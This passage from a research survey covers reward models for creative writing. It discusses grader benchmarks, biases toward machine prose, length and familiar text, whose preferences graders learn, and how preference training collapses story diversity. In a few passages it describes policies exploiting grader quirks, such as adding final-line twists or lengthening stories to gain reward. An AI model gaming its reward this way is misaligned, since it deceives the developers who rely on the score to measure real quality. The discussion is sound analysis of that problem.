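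The paper concludes that current reward models have mainly learned to detect errors, because their accuracy is 52.7% on its test, compared with 95% on RewardBench, a general benchmark that includes safety and factual accuracy. But the two benchmarks also differ in many other ways. A better test of this conclusion would put mistakes back into some of the same texts and see whether accuracy rose. The LitBench results also count against a strong version of the claim, since untrained judges scored more than 70% on pairs in which grammar rarely decided the winner.

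The preferred and rejected texts differ more in length than the paper's summary implies. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this gap, and the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. A grader that favors longer texts would therefore have had some advantage. The categories also include product manuals and meeting minutes, so the averages describe writing in general more than fiction.

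### Human stories against machine stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a third benchmark, StoryRMB, with 1,133 sets of four stories. The grader has to pick the best story in each set, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o did best among existing graders at 66.3%, ahead of Grok-3 at 62.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 56.8%. Dedicated reward models scored lower, between 14.9% and 49.7%.

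These figures look worse than LitBench's partly because the task is harder. For a rough conversion, suppose the three rejected stories are equally good, and extend the Bradley-Terry formula from two stories to four. If $g$ is the gap between the grader's score for the best story and its score for each of the others, then

$$P(\text{best of four}) = \frac{e^g}{e^g + 3}, \qquad P(\text{best of two}) = \frac{e^g}{e^g + 1}$$

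GPT-4o's 66.3% on StoryRMB corresponds to an $e^g$ of about 5.9, which would give about 86% accuracy on pairs. By this estimate, StoryRMB was considerably easier for GPT-4o than the Reddit pairs were for GPT-4.1.

Random guessing would score 25%, so a score of 14.9% needs a different explanation. Xia and colleagues found that existing graders did significantly worse when the correct answer was a human-written story, and concluded that the graders tend to prefer machine writing. That preference could produce a score this low. In 509 of the 1,133 sets, the best story is by a person and the other three are by language models, so a grader that never chose the human story in those sets and guessed at random in the rest would score about 14%.

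The paper's appendices show the same pattern in an LLM judge. One judging method chose the labelled winner 94% of the time when all four stories were written by machines, but only 54% of the time when one was written by a human. A policy trained with a bias like this would get higher rewards for writing in the style that language models already have.

The labels may exaggerate the bias, however. Xia and colleagues took the human stories from WritingPrompts, which LitBench also uses, and presumed that each was the best in its set. Annotators were asked only to confirm this or mark the set "unsure", so there is no separate count of sets where a machine story was better. They confirmed the human story in 509 of 600 sets, which the researchers kept, and marked the other 91 unsure. That share is surprisingly high for amateur fiction, since readers in Tutone and colleagues' study rated Reddit stories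 and machine stories about equally on most qualities.

The labels for the machine-only sets have the opposite problem, because they partly reflect the tastes of LLM judges. Four LLM judges first scored the stories. In the 230 sets where they disagreed strongly, people ranked the stories themselves. In the other 394, people checked the judges' ranking and kept it if they could not decide. Another LLM judge could therefore score well on these sets by sharing the first four's tastes. The drop from 94% to 54% probably reflects both a real preference for machine prose and a difference in who supplied the labels.

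Professional fiction provides a clearer comparison, and automated graders did badly on it from the start. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted a long-established psychological test of creative thinking into the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which has 14 yes-or-no questions grouped under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten expert writers applied it to 48 stories by professional authors and language models. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the professionals' stories. When language models answered the same questions, no model's answers correlated positively with the experts'. Those models are now several generations old, but Fein and colleagues' Reddit-trained grader also did no better than guessing, scoring 47% on a set of 144 comparisons labelled Art-or-Artifice. Training on Reddit users' preferences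 evidently did not teach it what professional writers value.

*Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts* (Haim, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines which features of a story predict its creativity ratings. The study used 997 very short stories, each written by a person around three given words, such as "organ", "empire" and "comply", and rated by four people. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,071 stories each to the same kind of prompt, and each rated its own stories and the human ones. The researchers turned every story into a network of linked words, on the theory that creative people connect distant ideas, and measured how often it used words for eight basic emotions. They then trained a separate program to predict the ratings from 13 of these features.

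The models' ratings of human stories differed from people's, and both models favoured their own stories. For human-written stories, the structure of the word network predicted both people's and models' ratings better than emotional words did. When the models rated their own work, emotional words mattered more. The models may judge their own prose by a different standard, or their stories may resemble each other in structure, which would leave emotion as the main thing that varies. None of the study's five comparisons included people rating the machine stories, so the study cannot show whether the models' high ratings of their own work were undeserved.

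### A grader trained to prefer human writing

To correct the bias, Xia and colleagues trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs. Their first attempt, which treated human stories as the winners and machine stories as the losers, scored below 30% on StoryRMB. The researchers suspect that the model learned to recognise superficial signs of machine prose, which was enough to sort the training pairs but taught it nothing about stories.

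They replaced those pairs with subtler ones:

- About 6,000 pairs match two human stories from the Chinese site Douban, and the one with more readers wins. The stories had no common prompt, so GPT-4o invented a premise that could have led to both.
- About 30,000 pairs match a human story with a version that a language model has deliberately damaged, for instance by giving it an ending that does not follow.
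- About 10,000 pairs match two machine-written continuations of a human story. The winner is by a model that could see how the human author had continued.

The remaining pairs, a little over half, each contain two machine-written stories with no human original. Either a language model chose the winner or the researchers preferred the larger model's story, so most of the training signal came from AI feedback. The researchers checked the assumptions behind the damaged stories and the guided continuations on 20 examples of each.

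StoryReward built on the open model Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% on StoryRMB, compared with 53.5% for Qwen3-8B used as a judge without this training. The version built on Llama scored 61.4%, below GPT-4o. On the sets where creativity most distinguished the winner, the Qwen version scored 78.8% and GPT-4o 63.7%. When the researchers replaced the damaged stories with ordinary machine-written pairs, overall accuracy dropped to 69.9%, the largest loss from removing any one of the three types.

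StoryReward's results are good evidence that a small grader can learn to score human stories above machine ones. They are weaker evidence of general taste, because the training and test sets both draw on WritingPrompts and are built on the assumption that the human version is better. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that StoryReward lags on sets containing only machine stories, which are what it would have to compare if it were used to train a policy.

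### Does it help to reason in writing?

The results of LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench appear to conflict on whether written reasoning makes graders more accurate. It lowered accuracy by about six points in LitBench, but the best grader in WritingPreferenceBench reasoned in writing and beat every score-only grader by at least 19 points in English and 17 in Chinese.

The LitBench comparison is the more controlled of the two because the researchers trained the same kind of grader on the same pairs with and without reasoning. But the grader learned its reasoning from explanations written by GPT-4.1, which was right only 70% of the time on these stories. The experiment therefore shows that imitating a weaker judge's explanations made the grader worse, but not whether a grader would benefit from reasoning it developed itself. Fein and colleagues also found that the judges' verdicts were more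 often right when their explanations discussed the plot. Most other features of an explanation had little connection with whether its verdict was correct.

WritingPreferenceBench does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Its seven graders differ in their base models and training data, and none of them is the top scorer with reasoning switched off. Two graders from the same series, with the same number of parameters and both reasoning first, scored 56.8% and 81.8% in English, so something other than reasoning must explain the 25-point gap. Among the LLM judges, Claude 4 Opus with extended reasoning scored 61.0% and o3 scored 48.1%, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which did not use extended reasoning, scored higher than both. Across the judges, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy. They write in their discussion that explicit reasoning is no panacea,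 which is hard to reconcile with the claim in their abstract.

The benchmarks also measure agreement with different people about different kinds of text:

| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench | StoryRMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Reddit users | 20 language models | language models, plus a Reddit user in 45% of sets |
| Who chose the winner | Reddit voters | trained annotators | LLM judges checked by people, or people alone; human stories presumed best |
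| Gap between texts | winner's lead at least a quarter of its upvotes | average marks of 2.9 and 1.6 out of 3 in English | varies |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Best untrained judge | 73% | 68.7% (English) | 66.3% |
| Best trained grader | 78% | 81.8% (English) | 75.0% |

Most judges could barely pick the better text on WritingPreferenceBench, even though annotators usually saw a clear difference between a publishable text and a predictable one. Several judges agreed with Reddit voters more than 70% of the time on LitBench, where the pairs should be harder because both stories had already pleased some readers. The annotators' scale may explain this, because it explicitly marks down competent but predictable writing. If judges like polish and convention, they will agree less with annotators who penalise convention than with Reddit voters. Such judges would be poor at rewarding originality,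 although neither study tests this directly.

In LitBench and StoryAlign, the best grader had trained on data resembling the test. Similar training data does not explain the 81.8% result, and the published comparisons contain no other explanation. All the judges in the table's three benchmarks came out in 2024 or 2025, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what newer models can do. The labelling problems would affect a new judge too.

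### From fixed pairs to a training signal

During training, a grader sees several stories by the same policy for the same prompt and has to tell which are better. LitBench includes one experiment close to this. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the paper's best Bradley-Terry grader scored them. Then 46 people in the US and UK chose between the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time.

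This is well short of 78%, even though the grader had chosen the pair it considered furthest apart. But the 78% is agreement with the combined votes of many Reddit users, while the 56.4% is agreement with single readers. If readers split 60 to 40 over a typical pair, even a perfect predictor of the majority would match only 60% of their choices. So 56.4% could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how much readers disagree. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 40 prompts. The first version of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge on the Reddit pairs, was at chance on these new stories. A five-point lead on a fixed test can thus understate the practical difference between graders, or a judge that does fairly well on human stories can fail on machine-written ones.

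A more encouraging test by Xia and colleagues shows that StoryReward can be useful for choosing among drafts. A Llama model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked all 16. StoryReward and five other reward models then selected one story from each set. People had ranked the choice of StoryReward's Qwen version above the other model's in 68% to 75% of cases and below it in 14% to 26%. In the rest, both models selected the same story. However, the five other models were weak, scoring between 15% and 50% on StoryRMB, and the comparison did not include GPT-4o.

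Picking the best of 16 drafts also leaves the model that wrote them unchanged. In training, the model learns from every score, so the kind of mistake a grader makes matters as much as the number of mistakes. Two graders that each get 78 out of 100 fixed pairs right can train quite different writers. Suppose the first makes its 22 mistakes more or less at random, and the second makes all of its mistakes by overrating stories with a twist in the last line. The random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of stories, but a model trained with the second grader can get extra reward by ending every story with a twist.

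The LitBench grader trained without length balancing had such a hidden preference. It reached 70% on a test set where length did not predict the right answer, yet it still scored the longer story higher in most pairs. A developer who looked only at the 70% might consider the grader nearly as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then find that a policy trained against it writes longer and longer stories. StoryReward may have a similar weakness. Xia and colleagues found that the stories it selects have more extreme variation in sentence length than the benchmark's own preferred stories. Human prose tends to mix very short and very long sentences, so the grader may be treating this mix as a sign of quality. A policy could easily learn to vary its sentence lengths. Finding out whether policies do exploit such preferences requires experiments that train them against the grader.

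Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a grader gets full credit whether it puts the better story ahead by 0.01 or by 10. GRPO, the training method that compares stories within a group, rescales the scores, but it still matters whether one story scores slightly or far above three similar ones. A grader could order every fixed test pair correctly but give a few stories wildly exaggerated scores, and its accuracy on those pairs would not reveal the problem.

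The most serious omission in these three benchmarks, for testing originality, is noise. Every LitBench story had at least ten upvotes from Reddit readers, WritingPreferenceBench filtered out texts with serious errors, and StoryRMB uses fluent machine stories and human stories from a moderated forum. The closest thing to noise in any of these projects is StoryReward's training set of damaged stories, which remain readable. These choices were reasonable for testing taste rather than the ability to spot gibberish. But a policy rewarded for originality may produce the strange, half-coherent writing that the benchmarks leave out, and a high score on any of them does not show that a grader would reject it.

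## Whose taste does the grader learn?

A grader's accuracy measures how often it agrees with particular people. LitBench's grader learned from Reddit upvotes and WritingPreferenceBench relied on trained annotators, while other developers use paid crowd workers or professional writers. Whose preferences a developer uses affects more than the cost, because these people often disagree about which stories are good. A grader that combines their preferences can undervalue stories that some readers love.

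### How a well-loved story loses

Suppose a hundred readers compare a daring bear story with a bland one. Forty enjoy the daring story 5 points more than the bland one, and the other sixty enjoy it 1 point less. On average, readers enjoy the daring story 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points more.

Now suppose a developer asks each reader only which story is better, and trains a Bradley-Terry grader on the answers. The daring story wins 40% of the time, so the gap in scores that fits the data is

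$$r_{\text{daring}} - r_{\text{bland}} = \ln \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx -0.41$$

The grader ranks the daring story lower, so a policy trained against it learns to write bland stories. This happens because the grader learns from readers' choices, which record which story they prefer but not how strongly. The gap between the two scores would be −0.41 whether the forty enthusiasts enjoyed the daring story half a point more than the bland one or 50 points more.

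The calculation assumes that readers always choose the story they prefer. If people choose less consistently when they care less, then how often they pick a story partly reflects how strongly they prefer it. Suppose each reader follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own enjoyment as the score. The enthusiasts then pick the daring story 99% of the time and the others pick it 27% of the time, so it wins 56% of comparisons. The gap becomes +0.24, which has the right sign but is far below 1.4.

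The figure of 1.4 also depends on the assumption that one person's five points are comparable with another person's one. Developers ask for rankings partly because they doubt this. Someone who rejects adding different people's points together could defend the majority's choice as fair, although majority rule makes most sense when everyone has to accept the same result, and readers don't have to because they can read different stories.

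Upvotes may treat divisive stories better, because a forum reader can upvote any story she likes enough to bother, without having to choose between two. If only the forty enthusiasts feel strongly enough to vote, the daring story gets forty votes and the bland one gets none. A grader trained on pairs sorted by votes would then learn to prefer the daring story. But upvotes also leave out everyone who stopped reading or never opened the thread. LitBench's data cannot show whether Reddit voters behave like this, because it contains vote totals rather than individual voters' tastes.

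### Experts and the public

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) had different groups judge the same stories. They asked 60 people and 60 language models for stories of up to five sentences that used three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", but avoided the obvious plot. Two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience, acting as the experts, rated 431 stories, as did three LLM judges. Another 96 non-experts recruited online rated 273 of these. The judges also guessed whether a person or a machine had written each story.

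| Judges | Creativity of human stories (out of 5) | Creativity of machine stories (out of 5) | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The experts and the non-experts disagreed about whether the human or the machine stories were more creative. If a developer averaged the two groups' ratings with equal weight, the human stories would score 3.02 and the machine stories 2.99. A grader trained on those averages would learn to rate the two kinds of story as about equally creative, even though each group rated them more than a point apart.

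The researchers then examined which features of a story predicted each group's ratings. The experts' ratings rose mainly with a story's embedding distance from other stories that used the same three words. The non-experts' ratings fell with that distance and rose with the number of different words in the story. The LLM judges showed the same pattern as the non-experts, but more strongly. If these patterns reflect real preferences, crowd workers' ratings would be a poor reward for originality, because they would push a policy towards wordy stories that resemble everyone else's. However, the analysis did not control for whether a human or a machine wrote each story. The machine stories were wordier and more alike, so any group that preferred them for any reason would show this pattern. Repeating the analysis on the human stories alone would help separate the two explanations.

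Two students are a small panel, and these two were closer to trained annotators than to professional writers. Trained annotators apply someone else's definitions, so a grader trained on their labels also learns the taste of whoever wrote the instructions. For example, WritingPreferenceBench's penalty for predictable writing helps if the aim is to reward originality, but it can hide that an annotator enjoyed a conventional story.

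A much larger study, by Deena Skolnick Weisberg and Sydney Sears of Villanova University (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), also found that the public likes machine fiction. According to Infobae's *Textos de IA o escritos por humanos* (2026), 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, and rated the ChatGPT stories higher for quality and for how absorbing they were. Weisberg suggested that the ChatGPT stories were easier to read and take in. But six stories are very few, and the result could depend on which three human stories the researchers chose. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) found a slight preference for two ChatGPT-4o stories over one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, but with only 20 readers.

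Other studies have found strong preferences for human writing. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five datasets to find out why the results conflict. Business students preferred the machine text 58% of the time in one dataset, while critics and professional writers preferred it only 2% of the time in another. But the students compared a small language model's film synopses with those of ordinary writers, while the critics and professional writers compared machine stories with fiction from the *New Yorker*. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from the readers' expertise.

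### Learning from an editor's changes

A grader can also learn what professional writers value from their edits. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that professionals had edited to remove problems such as clichés, purple prose and unnecessary exposition. Each edited paragraph is ranked above its original, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10. Because the two versions have largely the same content, the grader has to learn from the changes in the writing.

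The researchers trained a small model on 1,000 of these paragraphs and tested it on five sets of comparisons. They ran the same tests on GPT-4o and on Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text and was not trained to judge quality.

| Test set | Source of labels | Edit-trained grader | Pangram | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror (human against machine) | experts | 99.8% | 100.0% | 7.5% |
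| Art or Artifice (professional and machine stories) | experts | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| LAMP (machine paragraphs and their edited versions) | experts | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic (human against human) | experts | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena (machine against machine) | crowd | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |

The grader's average over the five sets is 74.3%, but its accuracy over all 4,729 pairs works out at about 70% because the sets differ greatly in size. Pangram's results show that a grader can do well on the first two sets just by recognising machine prose. That helps little on LAMP and Style Mimic, so the edit-trained grader's advantage on those sets is better evidence that it learned something about writing.

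LitBench's Reddit-trained grader scored 47% on the Art or Artifice comparisons, compared with 80.6% for the edit-trained one. The Reddit grader was trained only on human stories, so its training did not reward recognising machine writing. Pangram's score of 72.6% suggests that this skill could account for most of the gap. Reddit readers and professional writers may have different tastes, but the gap alone doesn't show that they do.

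On LM Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots' answers, the edit-trained grader did no better than guessing. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the crowd's judgements may be noisy, but the crowd could also have a consistent taste that the professionals do not share. A developer could tell these explanations apart by training a grader on some of the crowd's choices and testing it on the rest. If the choices were mostly noise, the grader would fail. LitBench's grader passed a similar test on Reddit votes, so a grader can at least sometimes learn public taste.

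The researchers also tested the grader on new machine writing. For each of 100 drafts, a model produced 20 edited versions, and the researchers discarded any that the grader scored below the original draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random edited version and the edited version the grader scored highest. They agreed with the grader's order 66% of the time. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

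Edits are a limited source of taste. The paragraphs are at most 400 words long, so the grader learns little about plot or endings, and editors mostly repair a draft rather than replace its idea with a stranger one. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledged that their grader had not fully learned to reward better human writing, so they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 by writing students published in prestigious magazines, all scored 7.5. They based these scores on the writers' standing rather than on ratings of individual paragraphs, so the grader also learned the taste of prize juries and magazine editors.

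### The author's name

Readers' judgements also depend on who they think wrote a text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in ninety-nine styles. They paired 30 of the retellings with versions by GPT-4 and asked 556 people and 13 language models which text better matched the named style.

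People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when the researchers swapped the labels, a difference of 13.7 percentage points between correct and swapped labels. Labels had a larger effect on the language models, which chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones, a difference of 34.3 points. Evaluators also praised or criticised the same features of a text depending on the label. This is a reason to be cautious about the explanations that generative reward models write, since a plausible explanation may have had little to do with the verdict.

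Other studies find the same bias in ratings of overall quality, a broader question than matching a style. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The bias persisted through several attempts to reduce it. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, readers in Weisberg and Sears's study rated stories higher when they were labelled as human, even though they also gave higher ratings to the stories that ChatGPT had written.

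During training, every story comes from the policy, so a penalty for machine authorship cancels out if it applies equally to all of them. It distorts the comparison when some stories look more machine-made than others. Hiding the author's name does not prevent this, because the experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study guessed the author correctly 94% of the time. Some of their low marks for machine stories may reflect a dislike of machine authorship. A grader trained on those marks could reward a policy for making its stories look less machine-made, whether or not that improves them. Such a dislike is less likely to explain the non-experts' preference, since they usually recognised the machine stories and still rated them higher.

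Readers' behaviour may be less sensitive to labels than their ratings are. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson showed 654 participants a short story labelled as human or AI-generated. The AI label lowered participants' ratings of the story, but it did not change how long they spent reading or how much they would pay or work to finish it. A grader trained on the ratings would learn a bias that did not appear in the readers' behaviour.

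### One standard or several?

Psychologists have long used agreement between experts to measure creativity. In the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, people who know a field judge work in that field, and their combined judgment is the measure. If they agree, they are presumably responding to something in the work, and a grader could learn to detect it too.

Some evidence suggests that experts' tastes overlap. Ismayilzada and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Agreement among their experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.90, depending on the question. Chakrabarty and colleagues' grader learned from one collection of professional edits and then predicted other writers' choices better than chance. It could not have done this if each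 professional's taste were entirely private.

But agreement does not show that a standard is the right one. The three LLM judges agreed with one another even more closely than the experts did, with agreement scores between 0.86 and 0.94 on the questions about creativity, and they rated machine stories 1.85 points higher than human ones. Trusting the experts over the LLM judges therefore requires some other reason, which might be that experts have read more and so recognise stale ideas. Experts may also agree because they trained in similar places. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited their nine writers through leading American writing programmes, so their results may not generalise to critics or novelists elsewhere.

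The opposing view is that there are many legitimate tastes, and that a single score treats differences between them as errors. The reversal in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study is the best evidence for this. Random carelessness by the non-experts could have narrowed the gap between ratings of human and machine stories, but it would not have produced a large preference in the opposite direction. Still, the 96 non-experts' tastes overlapped considerably. Their agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, which the researchers describe as fair to good.

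These results suggest that there are a few widely shared tastes, rather than one universal standard or a separate taste for every reader. If so, a developer who chooses the labellers is also choosing which readers the grader will suit. A grader trained on professional edits might suit a novelist's writing assistant, but many people who ask a chatbot for a bedtime story may prefer the unedited version.

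### Graders for particular readers

One remedy for pooling is to record how strong each preference is. A developer could ask for ratings, or measure how much people would pay or work to finish a story, as Abel and Johnson did. People use rating scales differently, so Marco and colleagues rescaled each reader's scores to give their least favourite text 0 and their favourite 1. This prevents generous raters from dominating, but it can also remove the differences in strength that the developer wanted to measure. If each reader in the earlier example had rated only the two bear stories, every preference would become a difference of 1. The daring story would average 0.4 and the bland one 0.6, so the bland story would win again.

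A second remedy is a grader that predicts a distribution of reactions instead of a single score. For the daring story, it would predict that 40% of readers gain 5 points and 60% lose 1. The developer could then decide whether to reward the average, the share of readers who love a story, or the reaction of the least satisfied readers. One choice per reader isn't enough to learn this distribution. A split of 40 to 60 could mean that readers belong to two camps, or that everyone is nearly indifferent and picks the daring story 40% of the time. Asking each reader about several similar pairs would help, because readers in two firm camps would always repeat their choice, while nearly indifferent readers would make the same choice twice only 52% of the time. Even then, the developer would need ratings or some other measure to learn how strongly each camp feels.

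A third remedy is to train a separate grader for each group or person. In the example, the enthusiasts' grader would score the daring story higher and the other readers' grader would score the bland one higher, so the policy could write differently for each audience. But averaging the two graders' scores would not recover how strongly each group preferred its story. If everyone in a group makes the same choice, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two stories' scores grows, so the final gap depends on when training stops rather than on how much anyone enjoyed the story.

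Marco and colleagues built something close to a personal grader for each of their 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a small program to predict which of two texts the reader would prefer, based on how the texts differed on 17 measurements. These included sentence length, variety of vocabulary, changes in emotion and predictability to a language model. They then grouped the readers by which measurements mattered most to the predictions. Sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading were important in one group, made up mainly of lay readers. Variety of topics, sentence rhythm and emotional changes mattered more in the other, which was mainly experts. Predictability mattered about equally in both groups.

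The two groups may partly reflect which texts people judged. Readers in the same dataset judged texts from the same collection, and none of the five datasets had both lay readers and professional critics. If emotion varied more in the stories critics judged, for example, it would have predicted their choices better even if they cared about it no more than other readers did. A better test would give both kinds of reader the same stories.

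Personal graders also need a lot of data from each person. Someone who ranks 20 stories provides 190 pairs, but they all come from the same 20 stories, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their grader on 1,000 edited paragraphs. A developer could start with a grader for a broad group and adjust it as the reader makes choices, but those choices would cover only the kinds of story she had already tried. If she had never read anything like an Icelandic saga, her past choices might not help the grader predict that she would love one.

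## Why does preference training make stories alike?

A policy can learn readers' preferences accurately and still write nearly the same story for everyone. *Mode collapse* is the loss of diversity after training, when a model keeps producing a few favoured outputs. The name comes from statistics, where the mode is the most common value in a data set.

The first descriptions were informal. In 2022, a pseudonymous writer called janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay about an OpenAI model that gave nearly the same answer every time to questions with many reasonable answers, such as a request for a random number. Janus blamed RLHF, then added a correction after learning that OpenAI had tuned this model by a different method. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who had published a large collection of GPT-3's poems in 2020, complained that ChatGPT's poems kept rhyming. Later measurements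 show that preference training narrows what a model writes, but that other training can narrow it too.

### From a mild preference to near-total dominance

Part of the cause is in the training objective, which is the grader's score minus the KL penalty, averaged over the stories that the policy writes. The score and the penalty fit under a single logarithm:

$$r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = -\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}}$$

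The values of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ do not sum to 1 over all possible stories. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x)$, gives a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, which is the starting model with each story's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

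Suppose the starting model writes conventional bear stories 60% of the time and unusual ones 40% of the time, and the grader scores every conventional story 0.5 higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a conventional story by $e^5$, or about 148. The odds rise from 1.5:1 to about 223:1, and unusual stories fall from 40% of the output to 0.45%.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 0.5 means that people prefer the conventional story 62% of the time. They would choose the unusual story the other 38% of the time, but the policy writes one less than once in 200 attempts. The grader's scores match people's preferences exactly, but maximising the score makes the policy write the mildly preferred kind of story almost every time.

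The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds of a conventional story multiplied by | Unusual stories after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 0.45% |
| 0.04 | 268,000 | 0.0002% |

A developer could preserve unusual stories by raising β, but this would also preserve bad ones. With β at 1, training reduces a story's probability relative to one that scores two points higher by a factor of only about seven.

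These figures describe the best possible policy, and real training usually stops before reaching it. GRPO also rescales the scores within each group, so its β of 0.04 is not directly comparable with the one in the table. The formula is still a good guide to the direction of change. In the formula, the KL penalty does not cause collapse by itself, since two stories with equal scores keep their original relative frequencies. Collapse occurs only when scores differ, but a small difference is enough. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 halves the share of unusual stories from 40% to 20%.

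### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters create such a gap because they favour familiar text. They call this *typicality bias*, and they base the idea on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to think better of text that is easy to read. To express the bias mathematically, they split the reward into the text's true merit and a bonus for being probable under the starting model:

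$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \epsilon$$

Here α is the strength of the bias and ε is an error term. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several stories are equally good, only the first factor affects their relative probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives two equally good stories probabilities of 60% and 40%. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the probabilities become 69% and 31%. If α is five times β, they become 92% and 8%. The effect resembles lowering the temperature, but it applies to whole stories rather than to each token.

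To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and checked whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from one base model and 0.65 using those from another, both clearly above zero.

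The estimate cannot be used directly in the formula for γ, because the researchers fitted it to log-likelihoods per token, while the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole text. For a 500-token story, 0.57 per token gives an α of about 0.001, so γ is only 1.01 when β is 0.1. The bias can still matter, because small differences per token add up over a story. If a typical token in the conventional stories is 1.65 times as probable as one in the unusual stories, the bias adds about 0.29 to a conventional story's score. In the earlier example, that alone would cut the unusual stories from 40% to about 4%, assuming the scores are on the same scale.

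Some of the apparent bias measured by α could be a reasonable preference for better answers. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may also be more probable. HelpSteer also covers general requests to an assistant, so it provides only indirect evidence about fiction.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind would measure the raters' taste more precisely, but it would not remove a real bias in that taste. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on the diversity of tuned models, argues that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve such a bias.

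### What each training stage removes

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with versions tuned to follow instructions and please users. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model chose 7 slightly too often. The tuned versions chose it far more often, and one answered 7 most of the time. Training had amplified an existing bias, as the formula would predict.

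Three of the models, the base model and two tuned ones, then wrote four-line poems on everyday topics. For each of four topics, crowd workers compared 15 poems, five from each model. In separate comparisons, they chose the more original poem, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics. The tuned models wrote the most pleasant poem on all four and the most preferred on three.

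The raters' preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Training on these preferences could still remove originality as a side effect, if the poems that people find pleasant are usually conventional. But the study is small, and choosing the best of five poems helps a model whose output varies widely. Some of the base model's originality may also have been noise. One of its coffee poems ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", and its poems had the lowest median rank for preference.

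Zhang and colleagues measured diversity at successive stages of training in Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage. They used the average embedding distance between poems that continue the same opening. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after the model learned to imitate demonstrations, and 10.8% after DPO, which trains directly on ranked pairs. Each of the two later stages removed about half of the remaining diversity, so preference training accounts for only part of the loss in this model.

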